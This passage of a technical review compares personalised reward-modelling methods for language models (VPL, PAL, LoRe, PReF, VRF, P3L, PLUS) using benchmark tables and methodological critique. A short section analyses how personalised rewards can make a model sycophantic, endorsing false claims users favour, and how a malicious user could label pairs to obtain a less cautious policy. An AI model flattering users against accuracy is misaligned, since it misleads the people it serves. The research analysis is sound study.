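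P-GRPO, a variant of GRPO, normalises rewards using a running average and standard deviation for each group of similar users. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, argue that ordinary GRPO gives too weak a training signal for groups whose preferences are very easy or very hard to satisfy. With pass-or-fail rewards, they calculate an average signal of 0.6 for groups that pass 10% or 90% of the time and 1.0 for a group that passes half the time. But P-GRPO's formula gives the same three values, so the example doesn't show an improvement. The methods do differ when every sampled response passes, because GRPO then gives no signal, while P-GRPO gives each response a signal of +1 if that group usually passes half the time.

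An experiment on MovieLens, a dataset of people's film histories, comes closest to a test of VPL with a language-model policy. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had to pick the film a user watched next, and VPL was one of the baselines.

| Method | Accuracy | Gap between best- and worst-served groups |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.9% | 12.5 points |
| GRPO, normalised by group within each batch | 73.7% | 11.2 points |
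| VPL | 75.3% | 23.2 points |
| P-GRPO | 75.7% | 11.3 points |

VPL was almost as accurate as P-GRPO, though its gain over GRPO narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054). It also nearly doubled the gap between the best and worst groups, which is a bad result for a method meant to help people who are poorly served by a single reward. That gap is a noisy measure, however. The study mainly rewarded the policy for naming the correct film, so it doesn't test training on rewards learned from pairwise choices.

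Other work adapts a language model's output to the user in different ways. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) infers from 10 responses how much weight a person gives each of a few shared reward functions. In a human evaluation, its personalised outputs beat GPT-4o's default ones 67% of the time. VISTA steers a language model directly with z. The federated variant of VPL trains a policy that takes z as an input, although its labels seem unable to represent different tastes. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) trains on users' own conversations and long-term history instead of inferring a vector.

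The full sequence, from a VPL reward model to a chatbot that people with conflicting tastes then judge, still seems to be untested.

### Flattery and malicious users

Poddar and colleagues warn that a personalised model could become sycophantic or help users pursue harmful aims. The first risk follows from the method, because if someone consistently picks responses that agree with them, the encoder can represent this as a taste, and a policy trained on r(s, z) will satisfy it. A pooled reward model would dilute that person's labels with those of people who prefer to be corrected.

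How serious this is depends on how much people reward agreement. *Position* (2026) calls sycophancy a predictable result of labels that favour affirmation, and cites OpenAI's withdrawal of overly flattering updates. Measurements of existing datasets suggest a weaker effect. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how far each response agreed with the user. In HH-RLHF, the preferred response agreed with the user more than the other response did in 35.5% of cases and less in 24.9%, a difference of 10.6 points. The difference was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries. The difference was often largest where the user was right.

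These averages are less reassuring for VPL, which is designed to find how users differ from the average. The preference for agreement was stronger when users signalled little openness to being contradicted, and z could easily encode this difference. The preference also varied by dataset. On moral or interpersonal claims that the graders considered invalid, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

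Training can amplify a small bias in the reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against AI judges told to reward values such as supportiveness, and compared it with models whose judges rewarded the opposite. The difference in inappropriate agreement (endorsing a claim that called for correction) grew from 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps to 3.0 after 1,000. They had selected 20 values likely to cause this, whereas 20 random values produced effects in both directions.

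Information about the user can have a larger effect even without personalised training. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 points across 14 models, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, which suggests that the models were adapting to the person and not just reacting to extra text. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also links stored user profiles to more agreement, but found no increase in GPT 5.1. It argues that a model can adapt its advice to someone's self-image and still give constructive criticism.

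None of these experiments used a reward conditioned on z, so they show that the risk is plausible but don't measure it for VPL. One could test this directly by training one policy on the pooled reward and another on the personalised reward, then comparing how often each endorses false claims.

Poddar and colleagues suggest several limits, none of which they tested:

- Use the distribution over users to detect rare or improbable behaviour.
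- Identify responses on which users diverge, as a sign of a disputed topic.
- Switch to a more universal perspective on sensitive topics, or let the developer list topics on which the model must not personalise.
- Stop or refuse when the model can't resolve its uncertainty about the user.

Detecting rare users is the least convincing of these. An unusual z may belong to someone with harmless minority tastes, whom VPL is meant to serve, and a malicious user can label pairs as an ordinary user would. For example, in a system trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness labels, anyone could get a less cautious policy by answering like a user who cares only about helpfulness. The density of z is also a poor guide to rarity if the developer trained the encoder without a KL penalty.

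A list of excluded topics is easier to enforce, because the developer can replace the user's z with the average user's z when one of them comes up. Wang and colleagues name factual information and safety-critical uses as areas where consistent behaviour may be better. They also recommend letting users see and change the preference group the system assigned them, but this is difficult when z is a vector of 1,024 numbers with no readable meaning.

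But flattery can appear on any topic, and r(s, z) combines accuracy and taste in one number. Suppose a false but agreeable answer scores −1 for accuracy and +2 for suiting the user, and a correction scores +1 and −2. The false answer then has a total reward of 1, and the correction has −1. A developer could prevent this by first using a shared model to reject inaccurate or harmful responses, then using the personalised reward only to choose among the rest.

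## Comparison with weighted sums of shared reward functions

In VPL, nothing fixes in advance how a user's vector affects the reward, so the encoder and the reward network have to work that out together during training. A simpler design fixes the relationship. Developers train K reward functions for everyone and give each user K weights. The user's reward for a response A is

r(A) = Σₖ wₖ φₖ(A),

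where φₖ is the k-th shared function and wₖ is the user's weight on it. BTL then turns reward gaps into choice probabilities, as in VPL.

### A two-function example

Suppose φ₁ scores detail and φ₂ scores brevity. A detailed answer scores 4 on φ₁ and 0 on φ₂, and a short answer scores 0 on φ₁ and 4 on φ₂.

| User | Weight on detail | Weight on brevity | Reward, detailed | Reward, short | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
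| Ana | 0.75 | 0.25 | 3 | 1 | +2 |
| Ben | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Cleo | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Ana and Ben have the same reward gaps as the two groups in the chatbot example. Nobody has to name the functions, because training adjusts them and all the users' weights together until they predict the labels. Recommender systems fill in missing film ratings in much the same way.

For a new user, the developer freezes the functions and fits only the weights. This is logistic regression with K unknowns, which is easy to fit because it has no poor local optimum. It needs roughly K informative answers, by the counting argument for ideal points. VPL also needs enough training users for its encoder to learn how a set of labels maps to z. With a weighted sum, the formula determines what each label implies about the weights, and the fit can keep improving with more labels than any training user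 gave.

Fitting the weights directly can overfit when labels are very scarce. If the weights must be non-negative and add up to 1, one choice of the short answer moves the best-fitting weight on brevity to 1. The model then predicts another short choice with 98% probability. If half of all users are like Ana and half are like Ben, Bayes' rule gives 79%. An encoder can learn from other users' data to make less extreme predictions. So we should expect an encoder to be most competitive with one to five labels, and a direct fit to outperform it with more.

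A weighted sum of two shared functions, ℓ and ℓ², can represent users with any ideal response length. Someone whose ideal length is m might give a response of length ℓ the reward −(ℓ − m)², which expands to 2mℓ − ℓ² − m². The last term is the same for every response, so it cancels when two responses are compared. But non-negative weights can't represent a user who prefers B to A if every shared function scores A higher. Even with negative weights, representing all 120 rankings in the bowl-placement test of Poddar and colleagues takes at least four functions. A nonlinear network could in principle represent them all with a single number for z. Adding functions lets the sum represent more preferences, but each new user then has more weights to fit.

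### PAL: mixtures of ideal points

*PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) represents each user by an ideal point and assumes the user prefers responses closer to it. This point is a weighted average of K prototypes that all users share, so a new user's labels determine only the K weights.

One version of PAL makes the ideal point depend on the prompt as well, and scores a response by the dot product between the ideal point and the response's embedding. This version is exactly a weighted sum, since each prototype's dot product with the response acts as one shared reward function. Ryan and colleagues also used a dot product when they re-implemented PAL. PAL's other version uses squared distance and passes the averaged point through a neural network, so its reward isn't linear in the weights.

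PAL works well on simulated users who fall into clear groups. In one test, each user had a single interest, such as art or mathematics, and said whether they agreed with various statements. Accuracy approached 100% once PAL had as many prototypes as groups and enough labels from each training user. With more prototypes, new users had to give more labels. In an image test where two groups liked different colour filters, PAL scored 95.2%, compared with 75.4% for a single shared reward.

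On TL;DR, a dataset of people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts, adding prototypes barely changed accuracy for training users, which was 59.3% with one prototype, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten. Chen and colleagues reasonably attribute this to the dataset's creators keeping only labellers who agreed with them often enough. There may therefore be little to personalise in TL;DR, which appears in several of the comparisons below.

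### LoRe: a linear layer and a few weights

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses about the simplest possible version of the weighted sum. A frozen reward model turns each response into 4,096 numbers, and one linear layer turns those into K scores. Each user's weights on these scores are non-negative and add up to 1. LoRe fits a new user's weights by minimising the BTL loss on that user's labels, with no penalty term.

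The table shows accuracy on unseen users. All the trained methods used the same frozen embeddings.

| Dataset | Labels per new user | BTL | VPL | PAL | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most diverse | 9 | 86.4% | 86.5% | 86.5% | 93.3% |
| PersonalLLM, moderately diverse | 9 | 87.2% | 84.1% | 87.1% | 93.6% |
| PersonalLLM, least diverse | 9 | 93.1% | 92.8% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| TL;DR | 50 | 64.3% | 62.7% | 63.8% | 66.7% |
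| PRISM | about 4 | 61.0% | 58.2% | 59.0% | 71.0% |

(The TL;DR row is for 150 labels per training user. With 100, VPL scored 62.1% and BTL 60.0%, one of the few cases where VPL came out ahead.)

Each PersonalLLM user's reward function is a weighted sum of ten reward models, which is the form LoRe assumes. This gives LoRe less of an advantage than it appears to, because the weights are very uneven. In the most diverse setting, nearly every user follows just one of the ten models. Even in the setting that Bose and colleagues call "near uniform", the squares of a user's weights add up to 0.55 on average, compared with 0.10 for ten equal weights. The users therefore nearly form ten clusters, which should suit VPL too.

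VPL only matched BTL on the most diverse users, so it apparently learned nothing useful about them. Bose and colleagues also found that VPL's user vectors hardly changed as they added labels. They conclude that VPL doesn't scale to large numbers of users, but posterior collapse would produce the same results.

In the moderately diverse setting, VPL scored 93.9% on seen users and 84.1% on unseen ones. Bose and colleagues call this overfitting. But seen users had given 45 labels each and unseen users only nine, so the gap may partly reflect having less information about the unseen users.

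### PReF: how many answers a new user must give

Shenfeld and colleagues allow negative weights in their method, PReF (personalisation via reward factorisation). Training the functions and weights together is unstable, partly because the solution isn't unique. For example, doubling every function and halving every weight leaves the rewards unchanged. PReF therefore arranges the labels in a matrix, with a row for each user and a column for each pair, and uses singular value decomposition to approximate it as a product of two smaller matrices. It uses these as starting values, then refines them in training with a penalty on large weights.

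This procedure needs many users to label the same pairs, but the users in the original PRISM data didn't. Shenfeld and colleagues instead used GPT-4o to simulate the PRISM participants, and 50 simulated users labelled each pair.

PReF chooses a new user's questions by how uncertain it is about the answer. If Δ is the vector of differences between two responses' K scores, the question's value is

√(Δᵀ H⁻¹ Δ), with H = Σₛ σ′ₛ Δₛ Δₛᵀ + βI.

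The sum runs over earlier questions, σ′ₛ is the slope of the logistic function at the predicted reward gap (largest when the prediction is near 50%), and β is the weight on the penalty. Suppose K = 2, β = 1, and the user has already answered four questions on which the responses differed by 2 in detail and not at all in humour. If the predictions for those questions were all near 50%, H is 5 for detail and 1 for humour. Another question of the same kind has a value of 0.89, while one on which the responses differ by 2 only in humour has a value of 2, so PReF would ask about humour next.

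With this rule, 15 answers worked as well as more than 40 answers to random questions. Five answers were enough to beat a single shared reward model. A separate reward model for each user needed over 500 answers.

The comparison with VPL and PAL used 84 users simulated by GPT-4o, each with two traits, such as liking concise and humorous responses. The table shows results for new users. (The paper's text calls the measure AUC-ROC, the chance that the model scores a preferred item above a rejected one, while the table's caption calls it a win rate.)

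| Answers from the new user | PReF | VPL | PAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 78% | 56% |
| 10 | 83% | 80% | 59% |
| 20 | 85% | 80% | 61% |

VPL matched PReF at five answers and then levelled off, while PReF kept improving. We should expect this if an encoder uses a few answers well but a direct fit makes better use of many.

It is also one of the fairer tests of VPL. Every method used the same 0.5-billion-parameter language model and had eight tuning runs. The users' preferences aren't defined as weighted sums, though giving each user two traits from a list of seven comes close. The paper doesn't specify whether VPL received the questions PReF had chosen for itself or random ones, so PReF's lead at ten and twenty answers could come partly from better questions.

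Shenfeld and colleagues also tested PReF on 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers. Each answered 15 questions and then compared 15 personalised responses with GPT-4o's defaults. They preferred the personalised responses 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). GPT-4o had produced these by revising the default responses, so some of the gain may come from the revision itself. Revising responses to suit a random user would have controlled for this.

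### Variational reward factorisation

PAL stores fitted weights only for the users in its training data. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) therefore modified PAL to use a network that predicts a user's weights from their five most recent posts.

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, April 2026) combines the weighted sum with a VPL-style encoder in a method called variational reward factorisation (VRF).

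1. For each labelled pair, a language model embeds both responses. A small network takes the average of the two embeddings and the difference between them, and outputs a normal distribution over z with mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ².
2. VRF combines these distributions by adding their precisions (1 divided by the variance) and averaging their means in proportion to precision. A label with mean 1 and variance 1 and another with mean 0 and variance 0.25 give a combined mean of 0.2 and a variance of 0.2.
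3. Each of the K shared reward functions has its own normal distribution in the same space, called a preference basis. VRF measures the squared Wasserstein distance from the user to each basis, which here is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations, averaged over dimensions.
4. A softmax turns the distances into weights, so the closest bases count most. With distances of 0.1 and 0.4 and a temperature of 0.1, the weights are 95% and 5%.
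5. The reward is the weighted sum of the K functions.

Adapting to a new user requires only one forward pass. This takes 0.6 milliseconds once the language model has processed the labels, compared with 0.2 milliseconds for VPL and 83 to 114 milliseconds for methods that fit the weights by gradient descent.

Training also changes the BTL loss. VRF treats the K functions' reward gaps as a distribution, with the user's weights as probabilities. If μ is the mean gap and v is the variance, the predicted probability is

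σ( μ / √(1 + πv/8) ).

For Ana, the two functions give the detailed answer gaps of +4 and −4. With weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the mean is 2 and the variance is 12, which lowers the prediction from 88% to 70%. This makes sense if the weights express doubt about which function Ana follows, but less sense if she wants a mixture of the two, because the formula can't distinguish mixed tastes from uncertainty. Pairwise accuracy depends only on the sign of the mean gap, so adjusting for variance can affect accuracy only through training.

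The loss has two other terms, one that pushes the bases apart and a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001. The prior is an equal mixture of the bases instead of a standard normal distribution, so the penalty pulls users towards tastes found in the population.

The user's variance measures uncertainty less completely than Lee and colleagues suggest. Two labels with means of 2 and −2 and variances of 1 give a combined variance of 0.5, the same as two labels in full agreement would. The network processes each pair separately, so contradictions between a user's labels can't increase the variance.

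### VRF's results

Lee and colleagues used a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for every trained method. The table gives accuracy on seen users, then unseen users.

| Method | PersonalLLM, most diverse | TL;DR | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTL | 90.3% / 90.5% | 61.5% / 60.4% | 60.0% / 60.2% |
| VPL | 86.4% / 86.9% | 58.7% / 56.7% | 59.6% / 58.8% |
| PAL | 88.8% / 89.3% | 61.7% / 60.6% | 60.8% / 60.8% |
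| LoRe | 89.4% / 88.6% | 62.3% / 61.0% | 60.4% / 59.7% |
| VRF | 95.6% / 95.1% | 63.3% / 62.4% | 62.1% / 61.6% |

(TL;DR is again the version with 150 labels per training user.)

PReF scored 94.4% on seen PersonalLLM users but only 81.1% on unseen ones. On unseen users in the two less diverse PersonalLLM populations, VRF scored 94.7% and 96.4%, BTL 91.0% and 94.6%, and VPL 87.4% and 91.5%.

VRF beats BTL by 4.6 points on unseen PersonalLLM users, 2.0 on TL;DR and 1.4 on PRISM. The gain for real people is therefore modest, and it depends on the details of training. On PRISM, replacing the modified loss with the ordinary one reduced accuracy on unseen users to 58.1%, and removing the term that separates the bases reduced it to 58.2%, both below BTL's accuracy.

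The baselines look weaker than they should be. LoRe can represent an ordinary BTL model by making all its functions the same, yet it scored below BTL even on PersonalLLM users in the training data. A collapsed VPL model should score about the same as BTL, so collapse can't explain why VPL scored 3.6 points below BTL on unseen users. Lee and colleagues say they tuned every baseline by its original protocol, but poor training or noise in z seems a likely cause.

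VRF was the most accurate method on unseen PRISM users at every number of labels tested, from one to nine per user. Its lead over PAL, the next best method, was largest with a single label, at 1.9 points. A single binary choice gives limited information about a person, so part of that lead probably comes from a better estimate of what people want in general. Replacing each user's labels with someone else's would separate this effect from the benefit of personalisation. On PersonalLLM and TL;DR, VRF was also ahead with one label, while LoRe and PReF improved with more labels. Labels in PersonalLLM are unusually informative, because every pair contains the user's favourite and least favourite of eight responses.

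In a final test, each reward model chose from eight candidate responses, and a GPT-5.1 judge compared the choices. VRF did best, but it had an advantage because GPT-5 mini had written the candidates in eight styles that came from VRF's own bases.

### Meta reward modelling

*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, January 2026) addresses the overfitting problem by learning a good starting point for the weights. Its method, meta reward modelling, takes one gradient step from shared starting weights w₀ using some of a user's labels, then tests the result on that user's other labels. Training adjusts w₀ and the shared reward functions so that this step works well for as many users as possible. It also places more emphasis on users whose choices remain hard to predict after the step.

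In the two-function example, suppose w₀ is 0.5 on each function and a new user picks the short answer. A step with a learning rate of 0.05 moves the weights to 0.4 and 0.6, which raises the predicted chance of another short choice from 50% to 69%. LoRe's full fit would raise it to 98%. A small step therefore has much the same effect as a prior centred on the average user.

The tests followed LoRe's setup on PRISM and TL;DR, with 20 random splits into seen and unseen users. The results below are for unseen users.

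| Method | PRISM | TL;DR, 100 labels per training user | TL;DR, 150 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTL | 64.2% | 67.8% | 68.2% |
| VPL | 64.0% | 67.7% | 67.9% |
| PAL | 61.4% | 65.9% | 66.7% |
| LoRe | 63.1% | 68.6% | 68.8% |
| Meta reward modelling, older embeddings | 64.9% | 69.0% | 69.5% |
| Meta reward modelling, newer embeddings | 65.2% | 69.6% | 69.8% |

Cai and colleagues emphasise the last row, but most of the baselines used the older embeddings. With the same embeddings, meta reward modelling beats BTL by 0.7 points on PRISM and by 1.2 and 1.3 on TL;DR.

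Much of this gain may not come from personalisation. With one shared function, a positive weight rescales the reward without changing anyone's ranking. Cai and colleagues found that going from one function to two improved accuracy only slightly, and adding more didn't help further. Their starting point does help the weighted sum. Training each user's weights independently lowered accuracy on unseen PRISM users from 64.9% to 63.1%, the same as LoRe.

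Accuracy rose steadily for every method as they increased the number of labels from unseen users. Meta reward modelling was the most accurate throughout, and its lead was largest with very few labels. VPL did well with any number of labels tested, while LoRe was weak with few labels and improved noticeably only with more. This again fits the expected pattern, but it contradicts the LoRe paper, where adding labels barely helped VPL.

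Cai and colleagues also report better results for the worst-served users. On PRISM, accuracy for the lowest-scoring tenth of unseen users averaged 37.9% with the learned starting point and 36.1% without it. These figures are hard to interpret because the tenth is selected using the same test results. Even if true accuracy were 65% for every user, the lowest-scoring tenth would average about 37% by chance with ten test pairs per user.

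### Three results for the same methods

All three of these studies tested BTL, VPL, PAL and LoRe on unseen PRISM users, so we can compare them directly.

| Method | Bose and colleagues | Lee and colleagues | Cai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTL | 61.0% | 60.2% | 64.2% |
| VPL | 58.2% | 58.8% | 64.0% |
| PAL | 59.0% | 60.8% | 61.4% |
| LoRe | 71.0% | 59.7% | 63.1% |

LoRe scored 10 points higher than BTL in its own paper but lower than BTL in both re-runs. Lee and colleagues used a different language model and a different selection of PRISM users. Cai and colleagues stayed closer to the original setup, using embeddings from the same family of reward models, the same rule for excluding users and the same number of random splits.

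The data must still differ somehow, because the pretrained reward model, without further training, scored about 57% on unseen TL;DR users in the LoRe paper and 63% in Cai and colleagues' test. On PRISM, the model's two scores differed by only about 2 points, too little to account for LoRe's drop from 71.0% to 63.1%. A ten-point gain from four labels per person would be remarkable on data this noisy, so the 71.0% deserves little weight until someone reproduces it.

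VPL's result is more consistent, since it did not beat BTL on real people's choices in any of the three independent studies. However, none of the teams had a stake in making VPL work, and none reports checking whether the trained model used z. VPL did much better on Shenfeld and colleagues' simulated users, who had clear traits and had all judged the same prompts.

### Principal directions in simulated control

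In *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (October 2026), Kalra and colleagues tested a related idea on simulated robots and driving. Their method, Preference-PCA Pluralistic Learning (P3L), embeds each recorded movement as a vector and subtracts the rejected movement's vector from the chosen one's. Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the few directions along which these differences vary most. P3L keeps each direction and its opposite as candidate rewards and weights them by how well they predict a new user's labels.

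One version of P3L uses annotator numbers to train the embedding, as VPL does to train its encoder. The other works with anonymous labels. This is consistent with the finding that anonymous labels can't reveal how much users differ, because PCA hardly uses the labels. Reversing a label reverses the sign of a difference, which affects the spread PCA measures only through the average it subtracts. The anonymous version therefore finds how movements vary, and the new user's labels show which of these variations matter to that person.

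Each simulated user cared about a single objective, such as reaching one of four goals. The table shows average accuracy on held-out pairs.

| Task | Users | One shared reward | VPL | P3L, annotators known | P3L, anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 3 | 70.2% | 66.7% | 84.9% | 78.7% |
| Reaching | 4 | 54.7% | 52.0% | 93.0% | 93.5% |
| Humanoid | 5 | 76.3% | 74.9% | 88.3% | 77.9% |
| Kitchen, two tasks | 2 | 50.0% | 50.4% | 100.0% | 90.4% |
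| Kitchen, four tasks | 4 | 55.3% | 51.7% | 78.4% | 72.2% |

The results for individual users suggest that VPL had collapsed. In the two-task kitchen, its accuracy for each user had a standard deviation of about 39 points across training runs, but the average for the two users stayed close to 50%. We would see this if the model gave both users the same reward, which fit one user's preferences but not the other's.

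Kalra and colleagues also tested users whose objective was missing from the training data, using 30 labels from each. On the reaching task, VPL averaged 42.3% accuracy, and the two versions of P3L scored 100% and 94.3%. VPL's accuracy for the four held-out goals was 36%, 33%, 0% and 100%, so it again seems to apply a fixed ranking that happens to suit some users. P3L is well matched to this task because two directions and their opposites provide four candidate rewards for four goals.

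VPL was also slow and unstable to train. On the humanoid task it took about five hours, while P3L took 7 to 14 seconds, though these times seem to exclude training the frozen network that embeds the movements. VPL's encoder produced numerical errors (NaN values) on the humanoid task with 5 or 25 labelled pairs, and in the kitchen with 30. Kalra and colleagues got it to train by reducing the context set to 20 pairs in the kitchen and one pair on the humanoid task.

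This makes the humanoid comparison very uneven. One binary choice can't distinguish five users, and P3L had 250 labels from each. The encoder in this study took a fixed number of pairs, so every context size needed a newly trained model. Poddar and colleagues' attention-based encoder doesn't have this limit, so it would have been better for testing how accuracy changes with more labels. On the reaching task, however, VPL remained well behind P3L when Kalra and colleagues tried it with context sets of 6 to 600 pairs.

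P3L's accuracy hardly depends on the number of labels, partly because it averages the log-likelihood over a user's labels instead of adding it up. If one direction gives every label a probability of 88% and its opposite gives 12%, their weights are 88% and 12% whether the user has provided one label or a hundred.

Pairwise accuracy can be a poor guide to how policies trained on these rewards behave. In the four-task kitchen, robots trained with P3L and known annotators completed the user's preferred task 66% of the time, compared with 10% for those trained with VPL. The anonymous version of P3L predicted 72% of users' choices correctly, but robots trained with it completed the preferred task only 5% of the time.

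## Comparison with past choices or a written profile in the prompt

Language models can read text, so a developer may not need a user variable. The system can put a user's labelled pairs in the reward model's prompt, before the response being scored. Or it can summarize those pairs in a description, such as "prefers short answers with sources", and put only the description in the prompt.

Either approach works with an off-the-shelf language model. A developer can also train the model on many users' labels with the BTL loss, and a trained model with past pairs in its prompt performs the functions of both VPL's encoder and its reward network. But VPL reduces a user's labels to a single vector before receiving the next question. A model with the pairs in its prompt can compare the new response with each of them. For example, if the new question is about cooking, the model can rely mostly on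 the user's past choices about cooking.

Putting past choices in the prompt makes it longer. Eight pairs of 300-token responses take up 4,800 tokens, not counting the questions, and the model has to attend to all of them whenever it scores a new response. A 50-word description is much shorter, but the reward model can't use anything the description leaves out.

### Writing the description

SynthesizeMe, the method of Ryan and colleagues, builds a prompt for each user in three steps:

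1. A language model reads each past pair without any information about the user, guesses which response the user chose, and explains the guess. The system discards explanations that led to a wrong guess. It repeats this on ten random subsets of the pairs and keeps the explanations that best predict some of the user's other choices.
2. The model turns these explanations into a persona, a short description of the user. Ryan and colleagues used PRISM users to optimise the instruction for this step automatically.
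3. The model repeats the guessing with the persona in its prompt, and the system keeps the most useful past pairs as examples.

The finished prompt contains the persona and the examples. Half of a user's pairs are used to build it, the next 20% to choose between candidates, and the last 30% for testing. The median Chatbot Arena user had seven pairs, which leaves only one or two for choosing. Accuracy on two pairs can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so picking the best of ten candidates is close to random for such a user.

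Ryan and colleagues checked the personas against a sentence or two that PRISM participants had written about what they wanted from a chatbot. GPT-4o-mini judged that personas written by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model matched their own user's statement 56% of the time and a random user's 46% to 47% of the time. The personas therefore contain some information about the individual, but most of what they describe would fit many people.

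SynthesizeMe does not train its language model to write descriptions that a reward model can use. *Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2025) adds this training. In its method, PLUS (preference learning using summarisation), a 3-billion-parameter language model writes a summary of the user, and a reward model scores responses with that summary in its prompt.

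VPL can train its encoder by passing gradients through z, but gradients can't pass through a choice of words, so PLUS trains its summariser by reinforcement learning. The reward is the log-probability that the reward model, given the summary, assigns to the user's actual choice on another pair. A summary that raises this probability to 88% gets a reward of −0.127, and one that leaves it at 50% gets −0.693. PLUS alternates between training the summariser this way and training the reward model on the new summaries with the BTL loss.

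PLUS's objective is VPL's prediction term with text in place of a vector. PLUS also penalises the summariser for moving away from the original language model. Unlike VPL's KL penalty, this penalty doesn't favour treating all users alike, because the original model's summaries already differ between users.

### Does a vector lose too much detail?

Nam and colleagues argue that VPL performs poorly on realistic data because it must compress everything about a user into a fixed-length vector. They cite earlier research in which compressing text into a vector degraded performance. Their results for a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen reward model seem to support this argument. Each user supplied two to four past examples (three for Pets), and the figures are averages over three training runs.

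| Method | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 | Pets, new animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTL | 58.1% | 53.5% | 49.5% |
| VPL | 58.4% | 54.2% | 44.8% |
| Past pairs in the prompt | 59.6% | 57.2% | 72.5% |
| Summary, untrained summariser | 59.9% | 56.9% | 85.8% |
| PLUS | 69.4% | 62.1% | 93.7% |
| Reward model told the user's type | 69.1% | 70.6% | 100% |

On UF-P-2, knowing the user's type was worth 11 points, and PLUS gained all of them. Past pairs in the prompt gained less than two, and reward models with 7 or 8 billion parameters still reached only 61% to 62% that way. (BTL's 58% suggests that this version of UF-P-2 includes some pairs on which the two users agree or tie.)

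The Pets result is the best evidence for using text, although few real tastes are as easy to name as a preference for one animal over another. Nam and colleagues trained every method on users who preferred cats or dogs, then tested it on users who preferred rabbits or birds. VPL's encoder had not been trained to represent a taste for rabbits, and VPL did no better than chance. A text summary can state that the user likes rabbits, and a pretrained language model already has the knowledge to apply that. Even the untrained summariser reached 86%.

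Too small a vector is unlikely to explain VPL's results on UF-P-2. The dataset has two types of user, so the vector needs to carry only one bit, and it has 512 dimensions. Written descriptions also don't seem to work better simply because they hold more detail. If they did, a stronger writer should have helped, but when Nam and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on summaries by GPT-4o, accuracy was 59.3%, no better than with past pairs in the prompt. Nearly all of PLUS's gain came from training the summariser. VPL may lose detail earlier, when a frozen language model reduces each long response to one embedding without having been trained on what matters to users.

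It isn't certain what the trained summariser learned to recognise. When Nam and colleagues removed the rejected responses from the past examples, accuracy on UF-P-2 fell only from 69.4% to 68.3%. Such a small drop is convenient, since chatbot users usually see only one response, but we would also expect it if the summariser had learned to recognise particular conversations from the training data. Nam and colleagues don't report reversing the labels, which would help check whether the summaries depend on the user's choices.

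### Results on real users

Ryan and colleagues compared prompts with VPL on filtered choices made by real people, 89 test users from Chatbot Arena and 378 from PRISM. They adapted the original VPL code and tuned it on separate users. The table shows accuracy with Llama models of 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, though they didn't run VPL on the largest.

| Method | Chatbot Arena: 3B / 8B / 70B | PRISM: 3B / 8B / 70B |
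|---|---|---|
| Prompt with no user information | 54.2 / 53.7 / 56.7% | 51.7 / 52.8 / 54.4% |
| SynthesizeMe, best prompt | 54.8 / 61.6 / 62.0% | 52.2 / 55.2 / 57.8% |
| VPL | 56.7 / 54.9 / –% | 58.3 / 58.2 / –% |
| Fine-tuned BTL | 69.0 / 68.3 / 71.5% | 61.7 / 64.3 / 63.5% |
| Fine-tuned, with personas | 69.0 / 67.3 / 72.2% | 61.5 / 63.1 / 64.0% |
| Fine-tuned, with personas and examples | 66.6 / 69.7 / 72.2% | 61.2 / 62.7 / 63.4% |

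The 95% margins of error for VPL and the fine-tuned models are nearly 6 points on Chatbot Arena and under 2 on PRISM. VPL clearly beat the best prompt on PRISM, by 6.1 points with the 3B model and 3.0 with the 8B model. On Chatbot Arena, VPL did better than the best prompt with one model and worse with the other, but both differences are too small to be conclusive.

VPL's lead on PRISM probably comes from fine-tuning rather than personalisation. VPL had trained on these datasets, but the models given SynthesizeMe's prompts had not. A BTL model fine-tuned without user information beat VPL by 3.4 and 6.1 points on PRISM and by 12 to 13 points on Chatbot Arena.

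This comparison is unfair to VPL. BTL doesn't need several labels from each user, so Ryan and colleagues trained it on the unfiltered data, with 43,532 training entries for PRISM and 23,025 for Chatbot Arena. They trained VPL on data from 280 PRISM users and 23 Chatbot Arena users. BTL's training data also included the test users' earlier choices, without identifying the users. A BTL model trained on the same pairs as VPL would have shown whether z helped, but the study doesn't include one.

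The last two rows of the table are a better test of personalisation, because the fine-tuned models were trained on similar data with and without the personas. Adding personas, with or without examples, changed accuracy by between −2.5 and +1.4 points, and all the changes were within the margins of error. Only about 60% of the PRISM training entries and 18% of the Chatbot Arena ones came from users with enough data for a persona, which may have limited the benefit.

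Prompts seem to improve as users label more pairs. With the 70B model, SynthesizeMe's accuracy on Chatbot Arena rose by about 0.8 points for each additional pair between 2 and 15, and five pairs were enough to beat the prompt with no user information. But to measure accuracy with N pairs, Ryan and colleagues kept only users who had at least N, so the results for larger N come from fewer, more active users. Accuracy did not rise this way on PRISM. Ryan and colleagues suggest this is because extra pairs from a PRISM user mostly come from the same few conversations and add little new information.

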